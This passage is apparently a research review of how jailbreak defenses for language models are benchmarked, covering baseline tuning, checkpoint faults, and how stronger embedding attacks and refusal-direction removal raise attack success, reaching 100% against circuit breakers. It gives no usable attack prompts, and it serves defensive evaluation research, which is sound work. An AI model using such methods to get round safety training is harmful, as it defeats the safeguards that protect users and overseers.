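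Their estimate is slightly low because it treats the observed results as if the same one could be drawn twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) introduced a version without this bias, as *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) recounts. Either version is far more informative than a single best score reported without the number of trials.

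The extra trials discussed so far found settings that really are better. But a setting can also look good by luck, and picking the best result favors the lucky ones. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that in manual tuning, the best measured result is on average at least as good as the best setting's true performance, and often better. If 20 settings all have a true ASR of 10%, and each is tested on 100 behaviors with independent measurement errors, the lowest measured ASR will be about 5% on average, half the true rate. Choosing the setting on one set of behaviors and reporting the ASR on another removes this error, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having searched more.

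### Fourteen methods under the same conditions

In metric learning, a network learns to map images to vectors so that images of the same class are close together. The usual test uses classes absent from training, such as bird species the network has not seen. Precision@1, also called Recall@1, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class. In the late 2010s, many papers reported higher scores with new loss functions.

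Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these papers had changed the network along with the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods that used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, while GoogleNet scores 41.1%. Some papers had also used better image cropping than they described. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network, which the code's developers credited with two extra points on CUB200, but the paper didn't mention it.

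Papers also compared new losses against poor results for the old ones. Many reported relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose implementation drew only $N/3$ triplets from a batch of $N$ images. For 32 images, with four from each of eight classes, that is about ten of 2,688 possible triplets. The implementation also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value tends to be around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

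Most of the papers also had no validation set. The researchers checked accuracy on the test images at intervals during training and reported the highest value, which is the selection by luck described above.

To see what would remain without these faults, Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus one combination of a loss with a rule for choosing training examples, on three datasets. All 14 used the same network (BN-Inception), image processing and optimizer. They tuned each one with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Each round took four training runs, each with a different quarter of the training classes held out for validation, so tuning one loss on one dataset took 200 runs. They then trained ten more times with the best settings and reported the average test accuracy with a 95% confidence interval.

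The table gives Precision@1 in percent, with the vectors from the four networks joined together.

| Dataset | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Lowest of the 14 | Highest of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 64.2 | 63.2, FastAP (2019) | 68.1, contrastive (2006) |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 79.1 | 78.5, FastAP (2019) | 85.5, CosFace (2018) |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 71.0, margin loss (2017) | 76.2, ArcFace (2019) |

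The scores were roughly flat when plotted against year of publication. On the bird photographs, a loss from 2006 scored highest. On the other two datasets, the best of the newer losses beat the contrastive loss by three to four points, well outside the confidence intervals. That is a relative gain of less than 5%, while papers in the field had reported gains of 100%.

Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a less strict procedure in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*. They reran 12 methods with the same batch size and, in most cases, vectors of 64 numbers. On CUB200, for example, the published scores were 42.6% for a triplet loss and 57.4% for the much newer ranked list loss, which had used vectors of 512 numbers. Under equal conditions, they scored 50.9% and 51.4%, so the lead shrank from about 15 points to half a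 point. As Musgrave and colleagues point out, this study didn't address tuning on the test set.

### Whether the triplet loss beats the contrastive loss

One of these results matters directly for jailbreak defenses because the circuit-breaker loss is a form of contrastive loss. Simko and colleagues motivate their defense partly by the view that triplet losses replaced contrastive ones in metric learning. But when Musgrave and colleagues tuned both losses, the contrastive loss scored higher than the triplet loss on all three datasets. The lead was clear for birds and cars, but for products it was half a point and the confidence intervals just touched.

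A performance gain that disappears with equal tuning is no longer evidence for the theory a paper offers to explain it. Musgrave and colleagues go a little too far in saying that if the gain doesn't exist, the theory must be invalid, since a theory can be right about an effect that is too small to matter. The theory here is that a triplet loss is more flexible because it compares relative distances instead of applying one threshold to every pair. Simko and colleagues give a similar reason for using a triplet loss on representations.

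However, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) found the opposite order in another large comparison, *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. They tested 14 losses on the same three datasets, all with a ResNet50 network, and averaged over five runs. They also found that the methods perform much more similarly than the literature indicates. But their results for the triplet loss depend heavily on mining, the rule for choosing which examples to compare. Distance-weighted mining selects negatives at a wide range of distances from the anchor, while semi-hard mining selects negatives that are close to the anchor but farther away than the positive.

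| Loss and mining rule | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, distance-weighted | 61.5 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Triplet, distance-weighted | 62.9 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| Triplet, semi-hard | 60.1 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Triplet, random | 58.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |

The triplet loss scores higher than the contrastive loss on all three datasets with distance-weighted mining, but lower on all three with random mining. Changing the mining rule shifts the triplet loss's score by 4 to 10 points, while switching from the contrastive loss to the best triplet version adds only 1 to 4.

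A small change to training can also erase the lead. Roth and colleagues occasionally swapped a negative example for a positive one so that the network wouldn't discard too much information. This raised the contrastive loss's score to 63.6% on CUB200 and 81.1% on Cars196, practically tying it with the triplet loss, which reached 63.3% and 81.2% with the same change.

The two studies differ in their networks, mining and hyperparameter searches, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the order of the losses. Musgrave and colleagues ran the triplet loss without a separate mining rule, which may have lowered its score. Roth and colleagues tuned each loss with a small grid search around its originally published values, which could have hurt a loss whose best values lay elsewhere. Fehérvári and colleagues judge the triplet loss more harshly than either study, calling further comparisons with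 its semi-hard version obsolete because it came last in their tests. But in their own tables, the prototype loss scored below it on both birds and cars with the Inception network. They did not test a contrastive loss.

Metric learning therefore provides little support for the idea that triplet losses are generally better than contrastive ones. The triplet defense also involves choices about examples, as mining does. It compares each harmful representation with the average of its batch and can add hard negatives. These choices could matter more than the form of the loss.

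### What happened when others adopted the protocol

Four years later, DeMoor and Prevost (2024), in *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, wrote that most papers in the field were still tuning on the test set. Their new loss scored 71.8% on CUB200 when tuned on a proper validation set and 72.6% when tuned on the test images. The differences on the other two datasets were 0.5 and 0.3 points. All three are small next to the effect of a better network, but the 0.8-point difference on CUB200 is larger than the new loss's 0.7-point lead over its closest test-tuned rival there.

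In an appendix, DeMoor and Prevost tested their own loss and a selection of older ones under the protocol of Musgrave and colleagues, with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, four-fold cross-validation and ten final runs. With the four networks' vectors joined, the new loss led on CUB200 by 2.4 points. It came slightly behind CosFace, from 2018, on Cars196 and slightly behind ProxyNCA, from 2017, on the product images. Under equal tuning, the new loss was a clear improvement on only one of the three datasets, while a reader of the usual results table would have expected gains on all of them.

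The appendix also shows that an old method can do badly when it is retrained with its old settings. On Cars196, the multi-similarity loss had a Precision@1 of 79.5% with vectors of 128 numbers. When a single network with vectors of 512 numbers was trained on all the training data using the same tuned settings, the multi-similarity loss fell to 61.4%, the lowest score in the comparison, while the new loss rose from 80.8% to 87.8%. A team that retrains circuit breakers on a new language model with the published settings takes the same kind of risk, because settings that suited one model may be poor for another.

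### Early stopping and weight decay in image classifiers

Adversarial training of image classifiers is a closer parallel to jailbreak defense than metric learning is, because it involves an attacker. The attacker changes each pixel slightly to make the classifier give the wrong answer. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps that increase the classifier's error, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Robust error is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right.

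After plain PGD training became the standard in 2017, researchers proposed many improvements. The best known was TRADES, which adds a loss term that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and many saw this as a substantial advance.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that much of the difference came from when training stopped. A plain PGD model reached a robust error of 43.2% soon after the first cut in its learning rate, then worsened to 51.4% by the end of training. TRADES also worsened, from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end. The published TRADES result came from a model whose training had stopped early. With early stopping and the same network and attack as in the TRADES paper, plain PGD training reached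 42.3%, slightly better than TRADES.

Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for these figures using the test images, which they acknowledge is bad practice. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the procedure on a smaller network with 1,000 images held out for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set, so choosing with the test images had contributed very little.

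They tried several other remedies for overfitting, and only one clearly improved on early stopping. Combining early stopping with a large set of additional images without human labels brought the robust error on the smaller network down to 40.2%. Because this gain came from more data, it is relevant to RepBend and the triplet defense, which train on different harmful texts than circuit breakers do. The stopping point is also relevant, especially for RepBend, whose loss can keep falling without limit.

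In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) then showed that the comparison by Rice and colleagues had itself been uneven. They listed the training settings of 21 methods and found three different values for weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of plain PGD training from 49.5% to 56.6% under a ten-step PGD attack. Accuracy on ordinary images rose only from 85.9% to 86.1%, so a team that tracked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

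TRADES had used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005 for plain adversarial training. The next table shows the robust accuracy (%) of both methods at both values, with the same network. The attack is AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

| Weight decay | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| 0.0005 | 52.2 | 53.8 |

Plain training with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one, which matches what Rice and colleagues found. But at equal weight decay, TRADES is ahead by about two points. Depending on which two of these four numbers a team compared, it could report anything from a 1.3-point loss to a 5.1-point gain for TRADES. TRADES is also less accurate on ordinary images at the higher weight decay, classifying 84.0% correctly compared with 86.1% for plain training.

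Pang and colleagues conclude that testing methods with their released code or checkpoints can underestimate effective ones, because the original settings may have been poor. After they retuned TRADES, it surpassed the previous best results on the AutoAttack benchmark. Equal tuning can therefore help a new method as well as an old one. They caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or tasks.

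### How far the comparison with jailbreak defenses goes

Both fields give a good reason to retune rival jailbreak defenses before believing a ranking. They don't tell us what the ranking would be.

Retrieval accuracy is an average over cases, while security depends on the worst case. Suppose five attacks each succeed on 2% of behaviors against one defense. Against another, four attacks never succeed and the fifth succeeds on 10%. Both defenses have an average ASR of 2%. An attacker who tries all five attacks succeeds on 10% of behaviors against the second defense, and on 2% to 10% against the first, depending on how much the successes overlap. Equal tuning could make two defenses' averages similar and still leave one with a serious weakness that the other lacks.

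The worst case also makes tuning less reliable. Metric learning teams can tune on the same measure they report, but defense teams often tune on an attack that takes less compute than the ones they report. Pang and colleagues, for example, tested a trick that weakens the attacks used early in training. In one version, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed, from 53.6% to 53.2%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.0%. A team tuning only on PGD would probably have kept the trick. The formula for the expected best score assumes that the score used for tuning is the one that matters, which is often false for defenses.

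The losses are also used differently in the two settings. A metric-learning system uses the distances between vectors directly to find similar images, while in a language model the distances matter only through the text that the later layers produce. Circuit breakers compare the same text in two copies of a model, whereas metric learning compares different images. Musgrave and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart and a triplet margin of 1 was large. The triplet defense uses unscaled vectors and margins of 500 and 1,500. The contrastive loss's better result on bird photographs is therefore weak evidence that circuit breakers would beat the triplet defense after equal tuning.

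The effect sizes from the image experiments don't transfer to jailbreak defenses either. Under REINFORCE-GCG, the gap between circuit breakers and the triplet defense on Llama 3 8B was 13.75 points, about twice the largest effect of weight decay in the image experiments. Tuning alone might not explain the gap, or language models might be more sensitive to their settings than image classifiers are. Finding out which is true would require retraining the defenses.

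Musgrave and colleagues cite similar critiques of work on recommender systems, network pruning and image generation, so the problem is not confined to metric learning and adversarial training. But a study that overturns a ranking is probably easier to publish than one that confirms it, so the known cases may overstate how often gains disappear.

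## How baselines were chosen and tuned in the jailbreak-defense papers

Simko and colleagues compared the triplet defense with the released checkpoints of circuit breakers and RepBend. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained all three defenses, and an unlearning method called RMU, to compare them with AnchorRep. The two papers therefore tested the same three defenses under different conditions, and some of their results disagree sharply.

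The table shows where each defense's settings came from. For released checkpoints, it gives the recipe their developers published. In the last column, "unstated" means the team making the comparison reports neither a search for that defense's settings nor the behaviors used to choose them.

| Comparison | Defense | Base models | Harmful training data | Steps | Layers in the loss | Search and behaviors used |
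|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simko and colleagues | Circuit breakers, released | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Texts from an uncensored model | 150 | 10 and 20 | Unstated |
| Simko and colleagues | RepBend, released | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak | 450 (Llama), 300 (Mistral) | 20 to last | Unstated |
| Simko and colleagues | Triplet, new | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak | 1,100 | 20 to last | Unstated |
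| Wertheizer and colleagues | Circuit breakers, retrained | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix | 150 | 18 to 30 | Unstated |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | RepBend, retrained | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix | 450 | Window of 11 | Unstated |
| Wertheizer and colleagues | Triplet, retrained | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix | 900 (Llama), 1,100 (Mistral) | Unstated | Second setting on Mistral after the first failed; behaviors unstated |
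| Wertheizer and colleagues | AnchorRep, new | The same two and three others | 30 AdvBench prompts | 200 to 600 | Middle layer | About 300 runs; held-out evaluation prompts |

The only real search for settings in the table is for a team's own method. The original circuit breakers paper fills one gap in the table by reporting that Zou and colleagues chose their settings using ready-made attacks on HarmBench's validation behaviors. Simko and colleagues later tested all the defenses on 80 behaviors from the same set, which could have helped circuit breakers a little. It could also have helped the triplet defense if its developers chose their settings on those 80 behaviors, but they don't say how they chose the settings.

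They acknowledge that their settings may not be optimal, because training and attacks need so much compute. The whole project took about 2,000 GPU-hours. REINFORCE-GCG alone would account for 800 of these, at 160 for each of five models. The remaining 1,200 would cover at most 100 training runs of the slowest version, which takes up to 12 hours, and fewer after counting the other attacks. We can't tell from these figures whether the team tried three settings or fifty.

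### Dividing up the triplet defense's gain

The triplet defense received much more training than circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues sampled 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts and trained for 1,100 steps with a batch size of 16. Steps multiplied by batch size comes to 17,600 for the triplet defense and 2,400 for circuit breakers.

To see how much the loss itself contributed, the team ran an ablation on four versions trained in the new pipeline, each adding one component to the previous one. The simplest resembles circuit breakers, and the second also pulls harmful representations together, as RepBend does. The third, the full triplet loss, adds a term that separates harmless representations from harmful ones, and the fourth adds hard negatives.

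The table shows results for embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B. Simko and colleagues tested each of 41 behaviors with six attack configurations and kept the most harmful result.

| Model | Successes out of 41 (StrongREJECT) | ASR (StrongREJECT) | ASR (HarmBench judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, released | 12 | 29.3% | 90.2% |
| RepBend, released | 16 | 39.0% | 73.2% |
| Circuit-breaker-like loss, new pipeline | 9 | 22.0% | 92.7% |
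| RepBend-like loss, new pipeline | 3 | 7.3% | 78.0% |
| Full triplet loss | 5 | 12.2% | 65.9% |
| Full triplet loss with hard negatives | 2 | 4.9% | 75.6% |

Attacks succeeded on 12 behaviors against circuit breakers and on 2 against the final version, as scored by the StrongREJECT classifier. The number fell by 3 with the move to the new pipeline, by 6 with the clustering term and by 3 with hard negatives, while the separation term raised it by 2.

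This counts against the paper's explanation, because the separation term is the part of the loss that neither rival has. Simko and colleagues conclude from the ablation that the term is important. They have some evidence, since the term lowered the embedding ASR by 12 points under the HarmBench judge and lowered the ASR under ordinary GCG from 1.4% to 0%.

They also measured how far each defense moves the representations of translated or randomly capitalized harmful texts, as a ratio to how far it moves those of the original texts. A ratio of 1 means it moves both equally far. The separation term raised the average worst-case ratio, measured by L2 distance, from 0.78 to 0.80. This is a small change, and the ratio doesn't measure whether attacks succeed.

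The evidence for the clustering term is much more consistent. With it, attacks succeeded on 6 fewer of the 41 behaviors under either judge, and the ASR under GCG fell from 7.1% to 1.4% with the HarmBench judge. The clustering term is therefore the best-supported part of the triplet loss, and RepBend already had it.

Attacks succeeded on 16 behaviors against RepBend's released checkpoint and on 3 against the RepBend-like version, although both use harmful texts from the same collections and act on the same layers. The RepBend-like version differs in its finite margin, mixed distances, loss weights and larger number of training steps. The margin may well be a real improvement, since RepBend's original loss has no natural stopping point.

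But the released Llama 3 checkpoint may also be a poor example of RepBend. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was 49.1%, compared with 75.4% for undefended Llama 3 and 73.8% for the RepBend-like version. It also lost 3.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, while Wertheizer and colleagues' retrained RepBend version of Llama 3 lost none. The released Mistral checkpoint doesn't show similar losses, so the problem seems to be with that Llama checkpoint or its settings rather than with RepBend in general.

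### Why the split is only approximate

The "circuit-breaker-like" loss only loosely resembles the original. It adds a KL term and uses mixed distances with a margin of 1,500, so it keeps pushing a representation until it has moved a long way, whereas the original loss stops once the representation is at a right angle to its starting direction. The 3 behaviors credited to the pipeline therefore reflect these changes to the loss as well as the data, layers and training time.

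The order of the steps also matters, because Simko and colleagues added hard negatives only to the full triplet loss, where attacks were already succeeding on just 5 behaviors. Hard negatives can be used with other losses, and they might help a circuit-breaker-like loss by more or less than the 3 behaviors gained here. If they work equally well with any loss, their contribution shouldn't count as an advantage of the triplet loss.

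The paper doesn't mention tuning the reduced versions separately, and not doing so would normally favor the full loss. The RepBend-like version still beat the full loss on embedding attacks under StrongREJECT. All four versions scored between 73.8% and 74.9% on GSM8K, so none gained its robustness by losing much mathematical ability. The ablation is therefore a fairer comparison than the one with the released RepBend checkpoint, but differences of two or three behaviors could easily be chance.

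### The same settings on Mistral

Simko and colleagues also trained the triplet defense on Mistral 7B with the settings they had used for Llama 3. Under embedding attacks with the StrongREJECT classifier, the ASR was 34.1% for the triplet defense and 41.5% for circuit breakers. This lead of 7 points compares with 17 on Llama 3 for the same version of the defense. With the HarmBench judge, the triplet defense did worse than circuit breakers, with an ASR of 97.6% compared with 85.4%.

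The team acknowledges that Mistral remains more vulnerable and may need further tuning. One reason to suspect the margins is that a margin of 1,500 is an absolute distance, so its effect depends on the length of the model's representation vectors, whereas a right angle is the same in every model. If Mistral's vectors are much longer or shorter than Llama's, the same margin requires a different relative change. The best margin for Mistral could be quite different, and nobody has reported looking for it.

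Mistral may be harder to defend, since circuit breakers also did worse on it than on Llama 3. Telling the two explanations apart would require a new hyperparameter search on Mistral for both methods. Simko and colleagues report no attack results on Mistral for RepBend or the hard-negative version, so their claim to beat both defenses is supported only by results on Llama 3.

### A fault in the released circuit breakers

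Downloading a released checkpoint avoids mistakes in retraining but keeps any faults in the release. Wertheizer and colleagues found one when they ran the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10. The released checkpoint scored 7.20 and the undefended model 6.44. The checkpoint's higher score was suspicious because safety training usually makes answers slightly worse.

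The released model often failed to stop at the end of its answer. In 120 of 160 responses, it continued with invented conversation turns, and 140 responses reached the length limit. Its answers to the first part of each question were 58% longer on average than the undefended model's. For one coding question, both models wrote the same code, but the released model then added several turns agreeing with itself. The judge gave the released model 9 and the undefended model 5.

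When Wertheizer and colleagues retrained circuit breakers, the extra turns disappeared and the MT-Bench score fell to 0.18 below the undefended model's. They attribute the extra turns to the released model's tokenizer, which has a different end-of-answer marker from the original Llama 3. This is plausible, but they also changed the data and the layers when retraining, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

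The judge was Llama 3 8B itself, which may be especially biased toward long answers. Multiple-choice tests don't reward long answers, and Simko and colleagues found almost no change in the same checkpoint's MMLU score. The fault is a good reason to distrust the high MT-Bench score, but it doesn't invalidate every result for the released model.

### How the AnchorRep comparison treated its rivals

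Wertheizer and colleagues say they retrained the competing methods with the official recipe from each method's code, but several of the settings they list differ from the published ones. Their circuit breakers act on layers 18 to 30, whereas Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. They list 450 steps for RepBend and give no separate value for Mistral, for which RepBend's developers used 300.

The triplet defense fared worst. On Llama 3, the team used the default settings in the released code, including a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. On Mistral, those defaults made the model answer every harmless test prompt with garbled text, so the team switched to the paper's settings. Mistral's MMLU accuracy still fell from 57.8% to 25.5%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices.

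Simko and colleagues reported 58.97% for undefended Mistral and 58.95% for their defended version. The two teams list the same number of steps, learning rate, batch size and main loss weights, yet the retrained model performed no better than chance. The margins listed for it are 2 and 3 instead of 500 and 1,500. Unless the code measures distance on a different scale, the retrained model had a different objective.

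The data are another likely cause. The retrained baselines all used WildGuardMix, both for harmful texts and for the texts on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Simko and colleagues had used ordinary conversations from UltraChat as their harmless data. When Wertheizer and colleagues used WildGuardMix for AnchorRep's borderline prompts (safe questions on sensitive topics) on Mistral, the share of garbled answers rose from 0% to 29%. For the final AnchorRep models, they took these prompts from XSTest instead.

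AnchorRep's harmful training prompts also resemble the test prompts more closely than its rivals' do. They come from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests for the main test, while the rivals trained on WildGuardMix. The team reports no overlap between AnchorRep's training and test prompts, but a request for bomb-making instructions appears word for word in both the list of training prompts and the example responses from the evaluation. One duplicate hardly affects an average over 2,000 attacks, but AdvBench also has many near-duplicates, such as several requests for guides to identity theft. On HarmBench, a separate collection, AnchorRep still cut Mistral's ASR from 11.8% to 2.0%, so its benefit isn't confined to AdvBench. There are no HarmBench results for the retrained rivals.

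### Three hundred runs for one method

Developing AnchorRep took about 300 training runs of 15 to 30 minutes each, or roughly 75 to 150 GPU-hours in total. Many of these runs tested ideas that the team later dropped, rather than tuning the final method. But the team chose the anchor, repulsion strength, learning rate, number of steps and other settings separately for each model. For the competing defenses, the team reports one setting per model, plus the failed first attempt with the triplet defense on Mistral.

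The team chose AnchorRep's settings by grid search on "held-out evaluation prompts", which may be the same prompts used for the reported results. One sign of this is that when the team compared anchors, it grouped the transferred attacks in the same way as in the final evaluation. If the prompts are the same, AnchorRep's scores are partly due to luck, because the team picked the settings that happened to do best on those prompts.

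AnchorRep depends heavily on tuning. Wertheizer and colleagues trained 20 variants on Mistral, changing one loss weight at a time, and every variant broke at least one of their limits on garbled answers, excess refusals or lost quality. Doubling the repulsion weight from 0.7 to 1.4 lowered the MT-Bench score by 2.34 points, nearly the same as the 2.36 points the retrained triplet defense lost on that model. For Llama 3, they chose a weight of 2.0. If another team had moved AnchorRep from Llama 3 to Mistral without retuning it, it might have looked as bad as the triplet defense does in this comparison.

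AnchorRep's advantage also lies in its side effects. It did less damage to ordinary answers than the retrained circuit breakers, RepBend and triplet defense, which is what its developers' search was meant to achieve. Against transferred GCG attacks, its ASRs were 1.1% on Llama 3 and 1.0% on Mistral, while the other three defenses all had ASRs between 0% and 1.9%.

Wertheizer and colleagues write that the trade-off between safety and usefulness "is not a tuning artifact" because it persists across architectures. But they tested the rival defenses on two models and didn't search for better settings on either. Their results show that these particular settings do damage, but can't rule out better ones. Trying even 20 settings per rival would be a much stronger test. For circuit breakers, which take about 20 minutes to train, this would need only around 7 GPU-hours per model, excluding the attacks.

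### Other base models and other attackers

Newer papers add more baselines but don't resolve the question of tuning. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compares circuit breakers with its own defense, which traces the internal pathways that jailbreaks activate and retrains them toward refusal. The paper tests both defenses on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with a collection of 70,000 jailbreak prompts. On Llama 3, the attack success rate was 16.4% without a defense, 14.8% with circuit breakers and 12.2% with JPU.

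Circuit breakers removed only a tenth of the successful attacks, compared with 90% in their developers' own tests on Llama 3. That gap is large enough to need an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the baseline was badly trained, since the attacks and judges differ. JPU also had an advantage because it trained on a random subset of the 50 harmful requests that the 70,000 test prompts come from. Wang and colleagues excluded the training jailbreak templates from the test, so JPU faced new wording but not always new requests.

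JPU's lead was smaller in some tests on other requests. With AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves jailbreak prompts, the ASR on the AdvExtent collection was 11.2% for JPU and 11.5% for circuit breakers. The gap was larger on MaliciousInstruct, where the ASR was 4% for JPU and 8% for circuit breakers.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO) addresses a different kind of attacker, one who tampers with an open model to stop it from refusing. The simplest such attack estimates the refusal direction and removes it from the activations while the model runs. Heretic, an automated tool, makes a similar change to the weights. DDO adds decoy signals so that the attacker removes the wrong direction. The paper mainly tests DDO against tampering, but also includes prompt attacks such as GCG and PAIR.

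The direction-removal attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DDO on six model families. This is evidence that DDO carries over to new models, but it doesn't show that circuit breakers, RepBend or the triplet defense do. In the main comparison with trained defenses, on Llama 3 8B, an attacker who repeatedly estimated and removed new directions reached an ASR of 65% against DDO and 58% against the best trained defense. A low ASR for prompt-based attacks therefore does not reliably predict how well a defense holds up when an attacker can edit the model.

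DDO also needed different choices for different models. Overwriting existing neurons worked better on Llama 3, Yi and GLM-4, while adding the decoy to the original weights worked better on Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Mistral. This supports the suspicion that using settings chosen on Llama 3 for every model will understate how well a defense can perform on some of them. Retuning DDO takes about two minutes per setting on one GPU. According to the paper, the trained defenses need 30 to 450 times as much GPU time, or roughly 1 to 15 GPU-hours per setting, which helps explain why teams rarely tune competing defenses.

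### Released or retrained

The case for using released checkpoints as baselines is that developers know which settings work for their own defense, while another team retraining it might misread their code. Released checkpoints are also the models that people can download and use. Simko and colleagues' choice to use them was reasonable for testing whether their finished model was more robust than the finished models already available.

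The Llama version of RepBend was a weaker baseline for judging which method is better, because it had lost much of its mathematical ability. Only the ablation showed that a RepBend-like loss could do much better in the new pipeline.

Retraining can equalize the data and software, and it is the only option for a base model that a defense's developers never used. But replacing a defense's training data with a common collection may remove part of the method. Zou and colleagues, for example, adapted their data for models with strong refusal training. A team that changes the data therefore also has to search for new settings, or the comparison will favor whichever method suits the new collection.

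Comparing a retrained baseline with its developers' results on the same base model can catch the worst failures. On Mistral, the retrained triplet defense scores more than 30 MMLU points below its developers' result, so AnchorRep's lead over it there is not good evidence against the triplet method. On Llama 3, retrained RepBend does better than the released checkpoint, at least on MMLU, so it is the more informative baseline for side effects on that model. Retrained circuit breakers garbled far fewer harmless answers on Mistral than the released checkpoint did (22% compared with 83%), but they used different layers and data, so they may not fairly represent the original method.

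## How stronger attacks change the results

Attacks need tuning as much as defenses do. If a team tries thirty defense settings to get a low ASR and then attacks the result once with default settings, it has barely looked for weaknesses. Apart from judging errors, a measured ASR is only a lower bound, because a better attack can raise it. The increase can be larger for one defense than for another.

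### Image defenses that failed a second test

Researchers first saw stronger attacks overturn reported defenses in image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defenses from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Each defense was reported to withstand attackers with full access to the network. They broke six completely and one partially. The two that held both used adversarial training, but the better known of them still classified only 47% of images correctly under attack.

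Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image increases the error fastest. The seven defenses that failed all made the gradient useless, whether by including a step that has no gradient, adding randomness, or chaining many rounds of computation. The usual attacks then fail, even though images that would fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues found such images by, for example, replacing the missing gradient with that of a similar, smoother function.

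They also list signs that an attack is failing for this reason. One is that attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do. Another is that an attack with no limit on how much it may change the image succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attack could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so any failure must come from a flaw in the attack.

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defenses were testing them against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defenses they retested, reducing most to the accuracy of a baseline model. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they picked, but they picked the 13 to illustrate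 different ideas, so their result can't be used to estimate what share of all defenses would fail.

By contrast, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same attack on every model. They used AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that Pang and colleagues later used to compare TRADES with plain adversarial training. It has no settings to adjust for each defense. They tested over 50 models from 35 papers, and a version of the attack that needs slightly more computation found lower robustness than the papers had reported for all but one model. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10% for 13 models but by less for most of the others, a much milder result than 13 failures out of 13.

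One of their experiments shows how superficial apparent robustness can be. Dividing all of a classifier's output scores by the same number doesn't change its decisions. For one published model, almost all the gradients were zero at the original scale, and the standard attack was ineffective. After the division, the same attack showed much more accurately how weak the model was.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, while Croce and Hein present their automatic attack as the minimum test for any new defense. These positions are compatible because a standard attack gives every defense the same test but may work better against some defenses than others. Checking this requires a tailored attack.

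### Circuit breakers under stronger attacks

Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler published a retest of circuit breakers within two months of the original paper. Zou and colleagues had reported that embedding attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral 7B and 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Geisler found these rates suspiciously low, because an attack that can change the input vectors without limit should succeed almost every time.

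The stronger attack differs from the original in three ways. It uses a different optimizer, because the original search was very sensitive to step size. It also starts the search from a meaningful sentence instead of filler characters. With the filler, the model would write the opening words that the attack aimed for and then repeat the filler. Finally, it collects 20 answers per behavior during the search and counts as successful if any of them is harmful.

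| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also judging 20 answers per behavior | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes needed no extra compute, and Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning. Nearly half of the originally reported robustness to embedding attacks therefore came from a poor attack.

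The third change differs because it gives the attacker 20 chances per behavior. It also gives the judge 20 chances to mark a harmless answer as harmful, although a manual check of a sample found only one such error.

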